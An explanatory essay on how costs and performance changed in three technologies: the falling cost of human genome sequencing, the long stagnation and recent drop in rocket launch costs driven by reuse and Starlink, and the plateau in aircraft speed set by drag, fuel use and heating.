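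NHGRI calculates the cost per genome rather than recording what an actual genome cost. It multiplies the average cost of reading one megabase (a million bases) by 3,000, the genome's size in megabases, and then by the coverage, the number of times a laboratory reads each base on average. Laboratories need repeated reads because single reads contain errors and come from random places in the genome. NHGRI assumed a coverage of 6 for the older machines and has used 30 since April 2008. For much of the period the centres mainly sequenced other organisms, including chimpanzees, honeybees and sea urchins. Wetterstrand and LoTempio report in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve* that human DNA made up most of the output only from 2009.

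| Period | Cost per genome | Fall | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95.3 million to $7.1 million | 13-fold | 20 months |
| October 2007 to January 2012 | $7.1 million to $7,666 | 932-fold | 5 months |
| January 2012 to April 2015 | $7,666 to $4,211 | 1.8-fold | 45 months |
| April to July 2015 | $4,211 to $1,363 | 3.1-fold | a single step |
| July 2015 to May 2022 | $1,363 to about $540 | 2.5-fold | 61 months |

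(The published per-genome figures after 2015 run three reports behind the per-megabase ones, so the $540 is the cost per megabase in May 2022 times 90,000.)

Until late 2007, the cost of sequencing fell slightly faster than under Moore's law, which halves cost every 24 months. During the steep fall that followed, the cost dropped 932-fold, compared with about fourfold under Moore's law. The decline slowed sharply in 2012, though people often date the slowdown to 2015. A single large drop in 2015 interrupted the slower trend, but even with that drop, the cost halved only every 32 months between 2012 and 2022.

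The last few figures rest on very little data. The centres produced enough sequence for about 18,000 genomes in the three months to November 2019, but for only 23 in the three months to May 2022. Manufacturers' prices are a better guide for recent years.

### Reading billions of fragments at once

Laboratories sequence a human genome by breaking the DNA into fragments, reading each one and working out by computer where it belongs, because no common method reads the whole genome from end to end. The Human Genome Project, which completed the first human sequence in 2003, used Sanger sequencing. In this method, an enzyme copies a fragment many times, and chemically altered bases stop the copying at random points, which leaves copies of every possible length. An electric field pulls the copies through a thin tube called a capillary. Shorter copies travel faster, and a detector reads a coloured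 tag on the last base of each copy as it passes. Each capillary handles one fragment at a time.

Massively parallel sequencing, which the NHGRI centres adopted for production in January 2008, works without capillaries. A machine fixes millions or billions of fragments to a flat surface and copies each one until the copies form a spot bright enough to photograph. In the most common version, the machine washes coloured bases over the surface, and one attaches to each fragment. A camera records the colour of every spot, and the machine removes the colour before the next round. After 150 rounds, it has read 150 bases of every fragment.

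The cost of reading one base is

cost per base = cost of a run ÷ (number of fragments × read length)

A Sanger machine with 96 capillaries and a read length of 550 bases reads 96 × 550 = 52,800 bases per run. At the October 2007 cost of $397 per megabase, a run costs about $21.

Compare the UG200, a 2026 machine from the American company Ultima Genomics. According to UMGC, the University of Minnesota's genomics centre, a run reads up to 20 billion fragments of about 300 bases each. That makes 6 trillion bases, enough for 67 human genomes at a coverage of 30. The chemicals cost $60 per genome, or about $4,000 per run, which works out at $0.00067 per megabase. The run costs about 190 times as much as the Sanger run but reads 114 million times as many bases, so each base is about 600,000 times cheaper. (The comparison flatters the UG200, since the Sanger figure also covers labour and machines.)

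Nearly all the difference in cost comes from the number of fragments a machine reads per run. A small parallel machine from Illumina, the largest maker of sequencers, reads only 4 million. Its chemicals cost just $417 per run, but a genome would need dozens of runs and cost $34,750, according to *Next-Generation-Sequencing.v1.3.22*, a comparison sheet by albertvilella.

Early parallel machines read only 75 to 150 bases per fragment, compared with 500 to 600 for Sanger machines. Short fragments are harder to place, so NHGRI raised the assumed coverage from 6 to 30, which reduced the saving by a factor of five. The method was also cheap only because the Human Genome Project had already produced a reference genome. Wetterstrand and LoTempio remark that the $1,000 genome is really a "$1000 alignment", meaning that a computer matches the fragments to the reference instead of assembling the genome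 from scratch.

### Grants, demand and borrowed technology

Public money helped start the steep fall. In 2004 NHGRI's parent body, the National Institutes of Health, invited applications for grants to develop cheaper sequencing. A mammalian genome then cost $10 million to $50 million, according to The Scientist's *NIH offers $1000 genome grant*, and the agency hoped to cut this 10,000-fold in ten years. In NHGRI's series the cost fell 15,000-fold between April 2004 and July 2015. Bio-IT World's *NIH Announces Last Round of Advanced DNA Sequencing Grants* (2014) reported the programme's final awards, $14.5 million for eight organisations. The slowdown had begun two years earlier, so the end of the grants can't have started it.

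The grants added research effort from outside any loop, but a production loop did operate on a smaller scale at the sequencing centres. Schloss describes in *Genome Technology Development Grants for the Human Genome Project and Beyond* how the centres bought new machines early, reported weaknesses to the manufacturers and helped other laboratories adopt the improved versions. Staff from several centres toured a Motorola phone factory to learn how an assembly line checks quality at every step.

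The production data suggest a far stronger loop than this, but most of the influence ran from cost to output. From October 2007 to January 2012 the centres' cumulative output doubled ten times, and the cost per megabase fell by 57% with each doubling. Over the next decade it fell by about 40% with each doubling, still twice the typical learning rate. NHGRI's sequencing budget fell from $124 million in 2007 to $110 million in 2011, yet the centres' quarterly output rose roughly 3,500-fold because each base had become so much cheaper to sequence.

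A fixed budget also weakens the production loop, because a 1% price cut buys only about 1% more sequence. The loop can then sustain itself only if the learning rate is at least 50%. Faster growth needed new buyers, such as hospitals and drug companies. Investors also paid for research in the hope of future sales. Ultima had raised almost $600 million by the time it first revealed its technology in 2022, according to GEN, a biotechnology magazine.

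Much of the progress in sequencing came from other industries. Parallel machines need sensitive cameras to photograph the spots and fast computers to turn the images into sequence. The UG200 holds its fragments on a silicon wafer like those used to make chips, and the wafer spins under two fixed cameras. A new machine from the Swiss company Roche reads the DNA electrically, using a chip with tiny pores in its surface, so it needs no camera.

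Chips and cameras improve far too slowly to explain a 932-fold fall in sequencing costs in 51 months. A more plausible explanation is that a change of method let sequencing take advantage, within a few years, of decades of progress in imaging and computing. The earlier Sanger machines had little use for a camera that could record millions of spots. Sequencing can make this gain only once, and afterwards its chips and cameras improve no faster than their suppliers improve them.

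There is little evidence of a tool loop in sequencing. The closest example is the reference genome, which was produced by sequencing and made every later human genome cheaper to sequence. This was largely a one-time gain, though, because a second reference would have saved much less. Sequencing may also help biochemists improve the enzymes that the machines use. But progress slowed after sequencing became a thousand times cheaper, whereas a strong effect of this kind should have sped it up.

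### Why the fall slowed

The slowdown coincided with the loss of competition. Illumina's machines soon produced most of the centres' data, and at the beginning of 2013 NHGRI stopped collecting figures on the two rival parallel systems. These figures record what laboratories pay, including the supplier's profit. A supplier with no serious rival can lower its own costs and keep much of the saving as profit.

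The drop in cost in 2015 shows there was still room for improvement. It came from Illumina's HiSeq X Ten, announced in January 2014 as the machine for the $1,000 genome. MIT Technology Review's *Does Illumina Have the First $1,000 Genome?* (2014) attributes the drop to faster chemistry and better optics. Wetterstrand and LoTempio put more weight on running many machines side by side. Illumina sold the machines only in sets of ten or more, starting at $10 million, so most laboratories could not afford them.

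Limited demand also appears to slow the fall in cost. High-capacity machines are cheap per genome only if their owners keep them busy. The larger version of the UG200 costs $1.25 million and can sequence over 60,000 genomes a year, according to Ultima Genomics. Spread over three years of full use, the machine adds about $7 to the cost of each genome. A laboratory that uses a tenth of the capacity pays $69 per genome for the machine, more than it spends on sequencing chemicals. Each new generation of machines therefore needs customers with larger projects, and only a few organisations have them.

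The wavelength of light sets a limit too, as it does in chip lithography. With visible light, a camera cannot separate two spots much less than a quarter of a micrometre apart, so a surface of a given size can hold only so many fragments. Manufacturers have not yet reached this limit. *Ultima Genomics Solaris 2.0* (2026) describes how Ultima doubled the number of fragments on a wafer in 2026 by shrinking the beads that carry them. Illumina (2026) plans a 40% rise in output per run on its largest current machine. Roche's electrical method avoids the optical limit.

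The costs surrounding sequencing also matter more now. *The cost of doing sequencing* (2010) worked through a hypothetical project in which preparing a sample's DNA for the machine, called library preparation, cost $200, or just over 1% of the $14,710 production cost. If library preparation still cost $200, it would now cost more than three times as much as the UG200's chemicals. McNerney and colleagues' model predicts this pattern, in which the parts that improve slowest come to dominate the total cost.

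### What new competitors changed

Prices fell again when rivals appeared. Ultima promised a $100 genome in 2022, and later that year Illumina introduced the NovaSeq X at $200 per genome. Illumina must have designed the machine long before Ultima's announcement, so competition may have affected its price but not its design. Ultima then cut its price by 20%, to $80 per genome (Ultima Genomics, 2025), and in October announced a price of $60 (Ultima Genomics, 2026).

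By March 2026 five companies were competing at the high end. Roche had priced a run of 16 genomes at $2,400, or $150 each, and two smaller rivals, Element and Complete Genomics, were promising $100, according to *Roche Axelios1 Run Pricing* (2026). Roche's price covers a mode that reads both strands of the DNA to catch errors. The same post cites a calculation by the blogger Nava Whiteford that a genome read from single strands would cost $30 on the machine, so Roche may be able to charge much less if it has to.

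The entrants still have to win over Illumina's customers. MedTech Dive quotes J.P. Morgan analysts who call Illumina's clinical customers "sticky" and report that laboratories moving to the NovaSeq X are in no hurry to switch to Roche. Large research projects seem more willing to change supplier. In November Ultima Genomics (2026) announced a major award from Singapore's national precision medicine programme.

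Competition has lowered prices, but not at the pace of 2008 to 2012. Ultima's price fell from $100 to $60 in about four and a half years, a halving every six years, or every three and a half years if counted from the commercial launch of its first machine in early 2024. Illumina's price fell from $1,000 in 2015 to about $200 in 2025 (Illumina, 2025), a halving every 4.3 years. The slowdown probably has more to do with the lack of another change as large as the move from capillaries to surfaces than with Illumina's dominance. If that dominance had been the main cause, five competing suppliers should have brought prices down much faster.

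A $60 genome and a $200 genome may also differ in quality. An internal comparison by Illumina (2025), which has an obvious interest in the result, found that Ultima measured the accuracy of its earlier machine on a subset that excluded 4.2% of the genome. It also found that the machine made six times as many single-base errors as the NovaSeq X on the full benchmark.

### List prices and full costs in late 2026

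Roche began selling its AXELIOS 1 sequencing machine in June 2026 (Roche, 2026). Manufacturers usually quote the price of the chemicals and other consumables for a run, but customers also pay for everything else. Some offers include more, such as Illumina's TruPath Genome, which comes with analysis and covers regions that ordinary short reads handle badly (Illumina, 2026). Human Longevity, a health company, sells clinical-grade sequencing directly to the public (Human Longevity, 2026).

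| Offer | Price per genome | What the price covers |
|---|---|---|
| Ultima UG200 | $60 | sequencing chemicals |
| UMGC, for outside customers | about $100 | sequencing service on an Ultima machine, without library preparation |
| Roche AXELIOS 1 | $150 | consumables for a run |
| Illumina TruPath Genome | $395 | all consumables and analysis |
| Human Longevity | $599 | retail price of a clinical-grade genome |

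UMGC charges by the wafer, so its figure applies only if a customer fills a wafer of 10 to 12 billion reads with human genomes. A customer with only a few samples would pay far more for each.

The retail price is ten times the lowest price for sequencing chemicals. If a company charges $599 and spends $60 of that on the chemicals, getting them free would let it cut its price by only 10%.

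## Spaceflight: four stagnant decades, then reusable rockets

A launch vehicle is a rocket that carries a payload, usually a satellite, into space. Engineers judge its engines by the speed of their exhaust, which was already close to its physical limit in the 1970s and has barely risen since. Customers care more about the cost of taking a kilogram to low Earth orbit, the region up to about 2,000 kilometres above the ground. That cost fell quickly in the 1960s, stagnated for most of the next four decades and then dropped sharply. The limit on exhaust speed explains why engines stopped improving, but not why launches stayed expensive for so long.

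### The rocket equation

A rocket accelerates by throwing mass backwards. If it throws out 1% of its mass, its speed rises by about 1% of the exhaust speed. The rocket gets lighter as its tanks empty, so each kilogram of propellant (the fuel and the oxygen that burns it) adds more speed than the one before. Adding up these small gains produces the rocket equation:

Δv = vₑ × ln(m₀/m₁)

Here Δv is the total gain in speed, vₑ the exhaust speed, m₀ the mass at liftoff, m₁ the mass after the propellant is burned, and ln the natural logarithm.

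Reaching low Earth orbit takes a Δv of about 9.4 kilometres a second. Orbital speed accounts for 7.8 of this, and the rest makes up for gravity and air resistance on the way. With an exhaust speed of 3.5 kilometres a second, typical of engines that burn kerosene or methane,

m₀/m₁ = e^(9.4/3.5) = 14.7

Propellant must then make up 93.2% of the liftoff mass, which leaves 6.8% for the tanks, engines and payload together.

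Suppose that tanks and engines make up 8% of a rocket's mass without its payload. In a single-stage rocket, they would take up 8.1% of the liftoff mass, but only 6.8% is left after accounting for the propellant needed to reach orbit. The rocket therefore couldn't reach orbit even with no payload. Rockets reach orbit by dropping empty stages along the way. If two stages each provide half the speed needed, 3.9% of the liftoff mass reaches orbit as payload. Raising the share of tanks and engines from 8% to 10% cuts that payload by 17%. Reusable rockets are difficult to build because landing legs, heat shields and propellant for the return trip reduce this already small payload further.

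### Engines near their ceiling

Hydrogen and oxygen are the most energetic propellants in practical use. Burning them releases about 13.4 million joules per kilogram of steam. If all of this energy went into moving the steam in one direction, the steam would leave the engine at √(2 × 13.4 million), or about 5,180 metres a second, which is the upper limit for any engine that relies on this reaction alone.

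The hydrogen engines on the Saturn V, the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon, reached an exhaust speed of about 4.1 kilometres a second in the 1960s. The Space Shuttle's main engine, developed in the 1970s, reached 4.4, or 86% of the ceiling for burning hydrogen. That speed leaves 12% of a single-stage rocket's liftoff mass for everything except propellant, and a perfect engine would raise this only to 16%. Nuclear engines, which heat hydrogen in a reactor, have a higher ceiling. Engineers tested them on the ground in the 1960s, but nobody has flown one.

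Launch costs can fall a lot despite the ceiling on exhaust speed. A kilogram in low orbit has about 30 million joules of kinetic energy, or 8.5 kilowatt-hours, which costs less than a dollar at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Rockets use far more energy than this, but the two-stage example burns only 23 kilograms of propellant for each kilogram it delivers. At an assumed 25 cents a kilogram, that propellant costs about $6.

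### From Saturn V to Falcon Heavy

*From Sputnik to Starship* (Terzi and Nicoli, 2026) estimates the cost of 4,405 launches from 1960 to 2025, including building and supporting each rocket but not developing it. In 2024 dollars, the average fell from $87,000 per kilogram in 1960 to about $20,000 in the early 1970s. It rose slightly after the Saturn V retired, stayed roughly level until the early 1990s and then fell to $3,868 by 2025. *Feasibility Study For Multiply Reusable Space Launch System* (2021) describes a longer stagnation, with costs averaging $18,500 per kilogram until about 2010.

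The table gives figures for individual rockets in 2024 dollars, adjusted with US consumer prices. Those for Saturn V, Titan, Delta and Ariane come from *Gas Core Reactors for Deep Space Propulsion* (2021), and those for the Shuttle and Falcon 9 from Jones (2018), in *The Recent Large Reduction in Space Launch Cost*. The Falcon Heavy figure comes from Charting the Rubicon, a financial newsletter. (Where a source states no base year, the conversion assumes the year in the table, or 2018 for the Shuttle.)

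| Rocket | Date of figure | Per kilogram, 2024 dollars | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturn V | 1969 | $8,300 | cost of one rocket |
| Space Shuttle | whole programme | $68,000 | average cost per flight, including development |
| Titan 4B | 2002 | $32,000 | reported launch cost |
| Delta 4 Heavy | 2002 | $12,000 | reported launch cost |
| Ariane 5 ECA | 2016 | $11,000 | reported launch cost |
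| Falcon 9 | 2018 | $3,400 | advertised price |
| Falcon Heavy | 2018 | $1,700 | advertised price |

The Saturn V was cheaper per kilogram than the Titan and Delta rockets that flew a generation later. Jones calculates that commercial launch cut costs by a factor of 20, but he compares the full cost of the Shuttle with the price of a Falcon 9. The improvement is about 3.5-fold over the Delta 4 Heavy and about 2.4-fold over the Saturn V. All the figures assume a full load, which rockets seldom carry.

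### Why launches stayed expensive

In the early 1970s most experts expected launch costs to fall sharply within a few years. *Gas Core Reactors for Deep Space Propulsion* cites forecasts of $400 to $600 per kilogram by the 1980s, in 2015 dollars. The Shuttle was supposed to bring costs down through reuse, but it made only 135 flights in 30 years. Each flight used a new fuel tank, and technicians spent months preparing the orbiter, the winged craft that carried the crew, to fly again. Such a programme needs a large permanent staff however often it flies. A workforce that costs $3 billion a year adds $600 million to the cost of each flight at five flights a year, but only $60 million at fifty.

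The Shuttle also used much of its lift capacity to carry the orbiter itself. According to *Feasibility Study For Multiply Reusable Space Launch System*, 65% of all the mass that rockets launched between 1990 and 2010 returned to Earth with the Shuttle. Most of that mass must have been the orbiters.

Other rockets flew once and fell into the sea or burned up. Their makers also had little chance to learn from practice, because the launches Terzi and Nicoli studied were spread across more than 330 rocket configurations, an average of 13 flights each. Within a family of related rockets, cost fell by only about 6% with each doubling of cumulative payload. Before 1995, costs within families rose, and the average cost across all rockets fell only because payloads moved to cheaper ones.

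The main customers had little reason to demand lower prices. During the Cold War, governments wanted reliable rockets of their own, almost regardless of cost. Many paid manufacturers their expenses plus a fee, so companies gained little by cutting costs. Competition in the United States weakened further in 2006, when the two main suppliers combined their launch businesses. *Competition, Procurement and Learning-by-Doing in the Space Launch Industry* (Su, Yang and Sweeting, 2026) calls this a "merger-to-monopoly".

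Even a large price cut would have brought in few new customers. According to an argument on NASA Watch, a website about the US space agency, launch accounts for 10 to 20% of the cost of a NASA science mission. At 20%, a 1% cut in launch prices lets a fixed budget pay for only about 0.2% more missions. With a learning rate of 6%, the same cut would have to bring in 11% more launches for the production loop to sustain itself. By NASA Watch's argument, free launches would increase demand by only about 30% even if spacecraft also became cheaper, which is too little to justify reusable rockets.

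High launch costs had also made payloads expensive, because designers spent a lot to save weight. Jones, in *The Impact of Lower Launch Cost on Space Life Support*, gives the example of long crewed missions, which had to recycle water and oxygen because launching replacements cost so much. Cheaper rockets could eventually lead to heavier, cheaper spacecraft, but only after designers changed their methods.

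### How reuse changes the arithmetic

NZAE's *Explode, reuse, recycle* compares rockets with airliners. A Boeing 777-300ER costs about $375 million and can in theory make 60,000 trips, so the aircraft itself costs $6,250 per trip. If an airline threw it away after one flight with 350 passengers, each ticket would have to cover more than $1 million of the plane's price.

A rocket's booster, or first stage, is its largest part and the easiest to recover, because it separates long before reaching orbital speed. If a booster costs B and flies n times, with refurbishment costing F between flights, then

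cost per kilogram = (B/n + F × (n − 1)/n + U) ÷ payload

where U covers what every launch needs afresh, such as a new upper stage, propellant and staff. Suppose that B is $30 million and U is $15 million. The rocket lifts 23 tonnes if it discards the booster, but only 17 tonnes if the booster keeps enough fuel to land. The table compares cheap refurbishment with refurbishment that costs half as much as a new booster. The inputs are round numbers for illustration, because SpaceX, the American company that makes the Falcon rockets, doesn't publish its costs per launch.

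| Flights per booster | Cost per kg, refurbishment at $1 million | Cost per kg, refurbishment at $15 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (discarded) | $1,960 | $1,960 |
| 2 | $1,790 | $2,210 |
| 10 | $1,110 | $1,850 |
| 34 | $990 | $1,790 |
| 100 | $960 | $1,770 |

If refurbishment is cheap, reuse pays off from the second flight, and ten flights bring most of the possible saving. After that, the upper stage and other costs of each launch dominate, so flying the booster 100 times instead of 34 saves only 3%. If refurbishment is expensive, even 100 flights cut the cost by less than 10%. The Shuttle had both expensive refurbishment and a low flight rate.

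SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the prospectus for its 2026 share sale, dates the first Falcon 9 booster landing to December 2015 and routine reuse to 2017. By the end of March 2026, one booster had flown 34 times. Long Yield, an investment newsletter, estimates that refurbishment costs about $250,000, which would put the Falcon 9 in the table's cheaper column.

But reuse can't explain the whole drop in price, because the Falcon 9 was already cheap when SpaceX still threw its boosters away. NASA had helped pay for the rocket's development through a programme called COTS, which gave companies fixed sums for reaching agreed milestones and let them keep whatever they didn't spend. Using a statistical test, Terzi and Nicoli find that costs began to fall faster in 2010, the year the rocket first flew.

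Customers have received little of the later saving. The advertised price of a Falcon 9 was $62 million in 2018 and is now $74 million, which is only slightly less after inflation. The blog Live in the Future estimates SpaceX's own cost at $660 to $880 per kilogram, or $15 million to $20 million per launch, while Long Yield estimates just under $28 million per launch. Either estimate implies that SpaceX keeps most of what reuse saves. Terzi and Nicoli warn that a company with so few rivals has a strong incentive to charge high prices, which reduces how much payload customers launch.

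### Starlink and the missing customers

SpaceX created the launch demand it needed with Starlink, its internet service, which uses thousands of satellites in low orbit. SpaceX launches these satellites at its own cost. The 122 Falcon launches it made for itself in 2025 would have cost $9.0 billion at the advertised price, or 79% of the $11.4 billion in revenue from its connectivity business, which is mainly Starlink. At Long Yield's estimate of $28 million each, they cost $3.4 billion. A separate company paying the full price would have struggled to build such a network.

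SpaceX's launches rose from 98 in 2023 to 170 in 2025, and the mass it put into orbit rose from 1,210 to 2,213 tonnes, according to figures it gave investors. By comparison, the whole world averaged 123 launches a year in the 1970s, the busiest decade before 2015. In the first quarter of 2026 SpaceX launched another 556 tonnes, 24% more than a year earlier. By then it had launched about 7,400 tonnes in total, more than three-quarters of it since the start of 2023.

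Nearly all the growth came from SpaceX's own satellites. Charting the Rubicon reports that internal Falcon missions rose from 63 in 2023 to 122 in 2025, while missions for customers stayed between 33 and 45 a year. The global figures also point to Starlink. Terzi and Nicoli find that annual payload grew 4% a year from 2000 to 2019, even though the Falcon 9 was on sale for half that time, and has grown 31% a year since 2020, when Starlink began serving customers.

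In the current production loop, Starlink's satellites need frequent launches, which spread the cost of boosters, launch sites and staff over more flights. Cheaper launches make it affordable to build a larger network, which attracts more subscribers. Practice itself seems to lower costs only a little. SpaceX's cumulative payload doubled about twice between the end of 2022 and March 2026. At the 8% learning rate that Terzi and Nicoli find within rocket families since the Cold War, two doublings would cut costs by only about 15%.

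Starlink's earnings also feed back into rocket development. Bloomberg's *SpaceX's Money-Losing Rockets Are Biggest Asset in AI Dream* (2026) reports that the launch business had an operating loss of $657 million in 2025, after spending $3.0 billion on research for Starship, SpaceX's next rocket. Without that research, it would have made an operating profit of $2.3 billion. The connectivity business earned $4.4 billion, enough to cover the Starship research.

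### Starship in late 2026

The Falcon 9 still discards its upper stage, which limits how far its cost can fall. Starship is a much larger rocket with two reusable stages. Its current version should carry 100 tonnes when SpaceX recovers both stages. Starship first reached orbit on its 14th test flight, on 28 September 2026, and released 26 new Starlink satellites.

The 15th flight, on 13 November, carried another 26. Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test* (2026) reports that the upper stage returned after about 22 and a half hours and was caught by the launch tower's mechanical arms, the first such catch. SpaceX had planned to catch the booster too, but it came down in the Gulf of Mexico after low fuel cut short its return burn, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Catches Starship as Flight 15 Booster Diverts Offshore* (2026).

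SpaceX has now recovered each stage of Starship, but never both from the same flight. According to Dinner (2026), in *SpaceX launches Starship on ambitious 22-hour Flight 15 test*, SpaceX had recovered three boosters of an earlier version and flown two of them again, but had not yet recovered one of the current version. SpaceX must still show that an upper stage can survive the heat of re-entry well enough to fly again without costly repairs, which the Shuttle never managed.

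### How far costs could fall

SpaceX aims to cut the cost of reaching orbit by at least 99%, from a historical average of $18,500 per kilogram to about $185 or less. At 100 tonnes per flight, $185 per kilogram allows $18.5 million for each launch. Starship burns roughly 5,000 tonnes of propellant, which would cost $1.25 million at 25 cents a kilogram. That is $12.50 per kilogram of payload, or about 7% of the target. A vehicle that cost $100 million and flew 100 times would add another $10 per kilogram. Most of the remaining $160 or so would go on maintenance, launch sites and staff.

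Starship's cost per kilogram for staff and launch sites depends on how often it flies. If staff and sites cost $1 billion a year, SpaceX would need 54 flights a year to bring this expense alone down to $185 per kilogram. Those flights could carry 5,400 tonnes, about 2.4 times what the company launched in 2025.

Starlink alone may not need that many. Dinner reports that each batch of 26 new satellites adds as much data capacity as ten Falcon 9 launches of current satellites. At one batch per flight, about 12 Starship flights could have matched the capacity that SpaceX added with its 122 internal launches in 2025. Starlink would have to add capacity roughly ten times as fast as it does now for Starship to fly as often as the Falcon 9 does for Starlink. Replacing worn-out satellites provides some steady demand. But Starlink's monthly revenue per subscriber fell from $99 in 2023 to $66 in early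 2026 as SpaceX expanded abroad and added cheaper plans.

Terzi and Nicoli's central forecast is a launch cost of $1,600 per kilogram by 2030 and $300 by 2040. They assume that cumulative payload grows by about 13% a year and that each doubling of that total cuts costs by as much as it has since 2010, which works out to roughly 60%. At the 21% learning rate they find for the whole period since 1960, the same payload growth would leave the cost at about $2,000 per kilogram in 2040. The faster rate will be hard to sustain without a new rocket, because most of the recent fall came from payloads moving to cheaper vehicles and SpaceX already launches more than 80% of the world's mass to orbit.

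*Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025) gives a more optimistic forecast, in which prices of $200 or less are plausible by the mid-2030s. But it argues that launches are unlikely to grow fast enough unless companies other than SpaceX also build large satellite networks. It proposes data centres in orbit as one source of demand, and SpaceX plans to start launching its own as early as 2028.

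Outside customers may also have to wait for lower prices. One Starship launch for Starlab, a planned commercial space station, will cost $90 million, according to Live in the Future. That is $900 per kilogram of the rocket's planned capacity, nearly five times SpaceX's cost target.

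## Aviation speed: fast growth until each gain cost too much

Launch costs began to fall again after decades of stagnation, but growth in aircraft speed never resumed. A Mach number is an aircraft's speed divided by the speed of sound in the air around it, which is about 1,060 kilometres an hour at the height where airliners cruise. The speed record for crewed aircraft doubled about every nine years from 1903 to 1967, when a rocket plane reached Mach 6.7, which is still the record. Airliners stopped getting faster even earlier. Apart from Concorde, they have cruised at about the speed of the Boeing 707 since it entered service in 1958.

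### Records and airliners

| Year | Record aircraft | Speed, km/h | Propulsion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1903 | Wright Flyer | about 50 | propeller |
| 1913 | Deperdussin racer | 204 | propeller |
| 1923 | Curtiss R2C | 430 | propeller |
| 1934 | Macchi M.C.72 | 709 | propeller |
| 1947 | Bell X-1 | about 1,130 | rocket |
| 1956 | Bell X-2 | about 3,370 | rocket |
| 1967 | X-15 | 7,274 | rocket |
| 1976 | SR-71 | 3,530 | jet |

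The three rocket planes were research aircraft that a bomber carried aloft and dropped. The SR-71, an American spy plane, holds the record for jets that take off under their own power. With the SR-71 as the end point, speed doubled only every 12 years.

The steady growth was made up of a series of S-curves. A propeller loses efficiency when its blade tips approach the speed of sound, and propeller aircraft gained little speed after the 1930s. Jets and rockets then took over. Even before that, flying faster took disproportionately more power, because the power needed to push a given shape through the air grows with the cube of its speed. The Curtiss of 1923 had about 500 horsepower and the Macchi of 1934 about 3,000, so a 65% gain in speed took six times the power.

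| Year of first service | Airliner | Cruising speed, km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 1936 | Douglas DC-3 | about 300 |
| 1946 | Lockheed Constellation | about 500 |
| 1958 | Boeing 707 | about 900 |
| 1970 | Boeing 747 | about 900 |
| 1976 | Concorde | 2,150 |
| 2011 | Boeing 787 | about 900 |

A flight from New York to London took seven to eight hours in 1975 and takes perhaps half an hour less now, according to *When Technology Hits a Wall* (2026), an article in the consultancy Korn Ferry's magazine.

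### Drag near the speed of sound

Pressure changes travel through air at the speed of sound, so at low speeds they travel ahead of an aircraft and the air begins to part before the wing arrives. Air speeds up as it passes over a wing, so when an aircraft flies at about Mach 0.8, some of this air is already supersonic. It then slows abruptly in a shock wave, which turns some of the aircraft's energy into heat. This loss acts as extra drag, called wave drag. Swept-back wings delay it to slightly higher speeds. Airliners cruise at Mach 0.78 to 0.85 because drag climbs steeply just above that range.

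Past Mach 1, shock waves form along the whole aircraft and create wave drag. For a simple thin wing, the wave drag caused by its thickness is proportional to the square of the ratio of its thickness to its front-to-back width. That ratio was about 3% for Concorde's wing, compared with roughly 10% for an ordinary airliner's. Thin wings are harder to make strong, and short, slender ones lift poorly at low speed. Even with its thin wing, Concorde had to inject extra fuel into its exhaust to accelerate from Mach 0.95 to Mach 1.7.

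Engineers summarise a wing's performance by its lift-to-drag ratio. A ratio of 17, typical of the early 747, means that the engines must push with one-seventeenth of the aircraft's weight to keep it flying level. Dietrich Küchemann, an aerodynamicist whose work shaped Concorde's wing, proposed a rule of thumb for the best ratio that a supersonic aircraft can achieve at Mach number M:

lift-to-drag ratio = 4(M + 3)/M

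At Mach 2 this gives 4 × 5/2 = 10. The ratio falls to 7.75 at Mach 3.2 and approaches 4 at very high speeds. Concorde achieved only a little over 7.

### What the drag does to fuel

The Breguet range equation, named after a French aircraft maker, converts these ratios into fuel:

range = (h/g) × η × (L/D) × ln(m₀/m₁)

Here h is the energy in a kilogram of fuel, g the acceleration due to gravity, η the share of the fuel's energy that the engines turn into useful work, L/D the lift-to-drag ratio, and m₀ and m₁ the aircraft's mass at the start and end of the flight. For jet fuel, h/g is about 4,400 kilometres. The logarithm appears, as in the rocket equation, because an aircraft has to carry the fuel it will burn later.

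Take a flight of 6,000 kilometres, slightly more than the distance from Paris to New York. Concorde's engines were about 41% efficient at Mach 2, which was excellent, and its lift-to-drag ratio was about 7.3. Then

m₀/m₁ = e^(6,000/(4,400 × 0.41 × 7.3)) = 1.58

so fuel makes up 37% of the mass at the start. For an early 747, with an efficiency of about 33% and a ratio of 17, the same calculation gives 22%. Higher speed made Concorde's engines more efficient, but not by enough to make up for the drag.

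In practice Concorde could carry about 95 tonnes of fuel in a takeoff mass of 185 tonnes, since it also had to climb, accelerate and keep a reserve. A full load of 100 passengers with bags weighed around 10 tonnes. If its lift-to-drag ratio had been 10% worse, the cruise alone would have needed nearly 6 tonnes more fuel, more than half the payload. At supersonic speeds, small aerodynamic losses can therefore take up much of the payload, as a slightly heavier tank can in a rocket.

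The equation also explains Concorde's reputation for high fuel use. Per tonne of aircraft, Concorde used about 1.9 times as much fuel per kilometre as the 747. It also weighed about 1.85 tonnes per seat at takeoff, twice the 747's 0.9, so it used nearly four times as much fuel per seat. Korn Ferry puts Concorde at about 16 passenger-miles per gallon and a typical 747 at 50 to 80, three to five times as many.

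### Heating

Air that comes to a stop against an aircraft's nose turns its energy of motion into heat. If T is the temperature of the surrounding air in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero), the air at the nose reaches

T × (1 + 0.2M²)

The temperature rise depends on the square of the Mach number, so doubling the speed quadruples it. The air at cruising height is about −57°C, or 217 kelvins. At Mach 2 the rise is 217 × 0.2 × 4 ≈ 174 degrees, which takes Concorde's nose to about 117°C. At Mach 3.2 the rise is 444 degrees, which heated the air at the SR-71's nose to nearly 390°C.

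| Mach number | Aircraft | Küchemann's lift-to-drag ratio | Air temperature at the nose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | Boeing 787 | does not apply | −25°C |
| 1.7 | Overture (planned) | 11.1 | 69°C |
| 2.0 | Concorde | 10.0 | 117°C |
| 2.7 | Boeing 2707 (cancelled) | 8.4 | 259°C |
| 3.2 | SR-71 | 7.8 | 387°C |

Concorde's makers chose an aluminium alloy and set a limit of 127°C at the nose, which the aircraft would reach at about Mach 2.06. Aluminium weakens as it gets hotter, so Concorde could not have flown much faster without a different material. Lockheed built most of the SR-71 from titanium, which withstands the heat but is expensive and difficult to machine. The air entering its engines could not exceed 427°C, which limited the aircraft to about Mach 3.3.

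The formula gives a temperature of roughly 1,900°C for the X-15's record flight. The skin stayed cooler because the aircraft spent so little time at top speed. The heat still burned through parts of the lower tail, and that X-15 never flew again.

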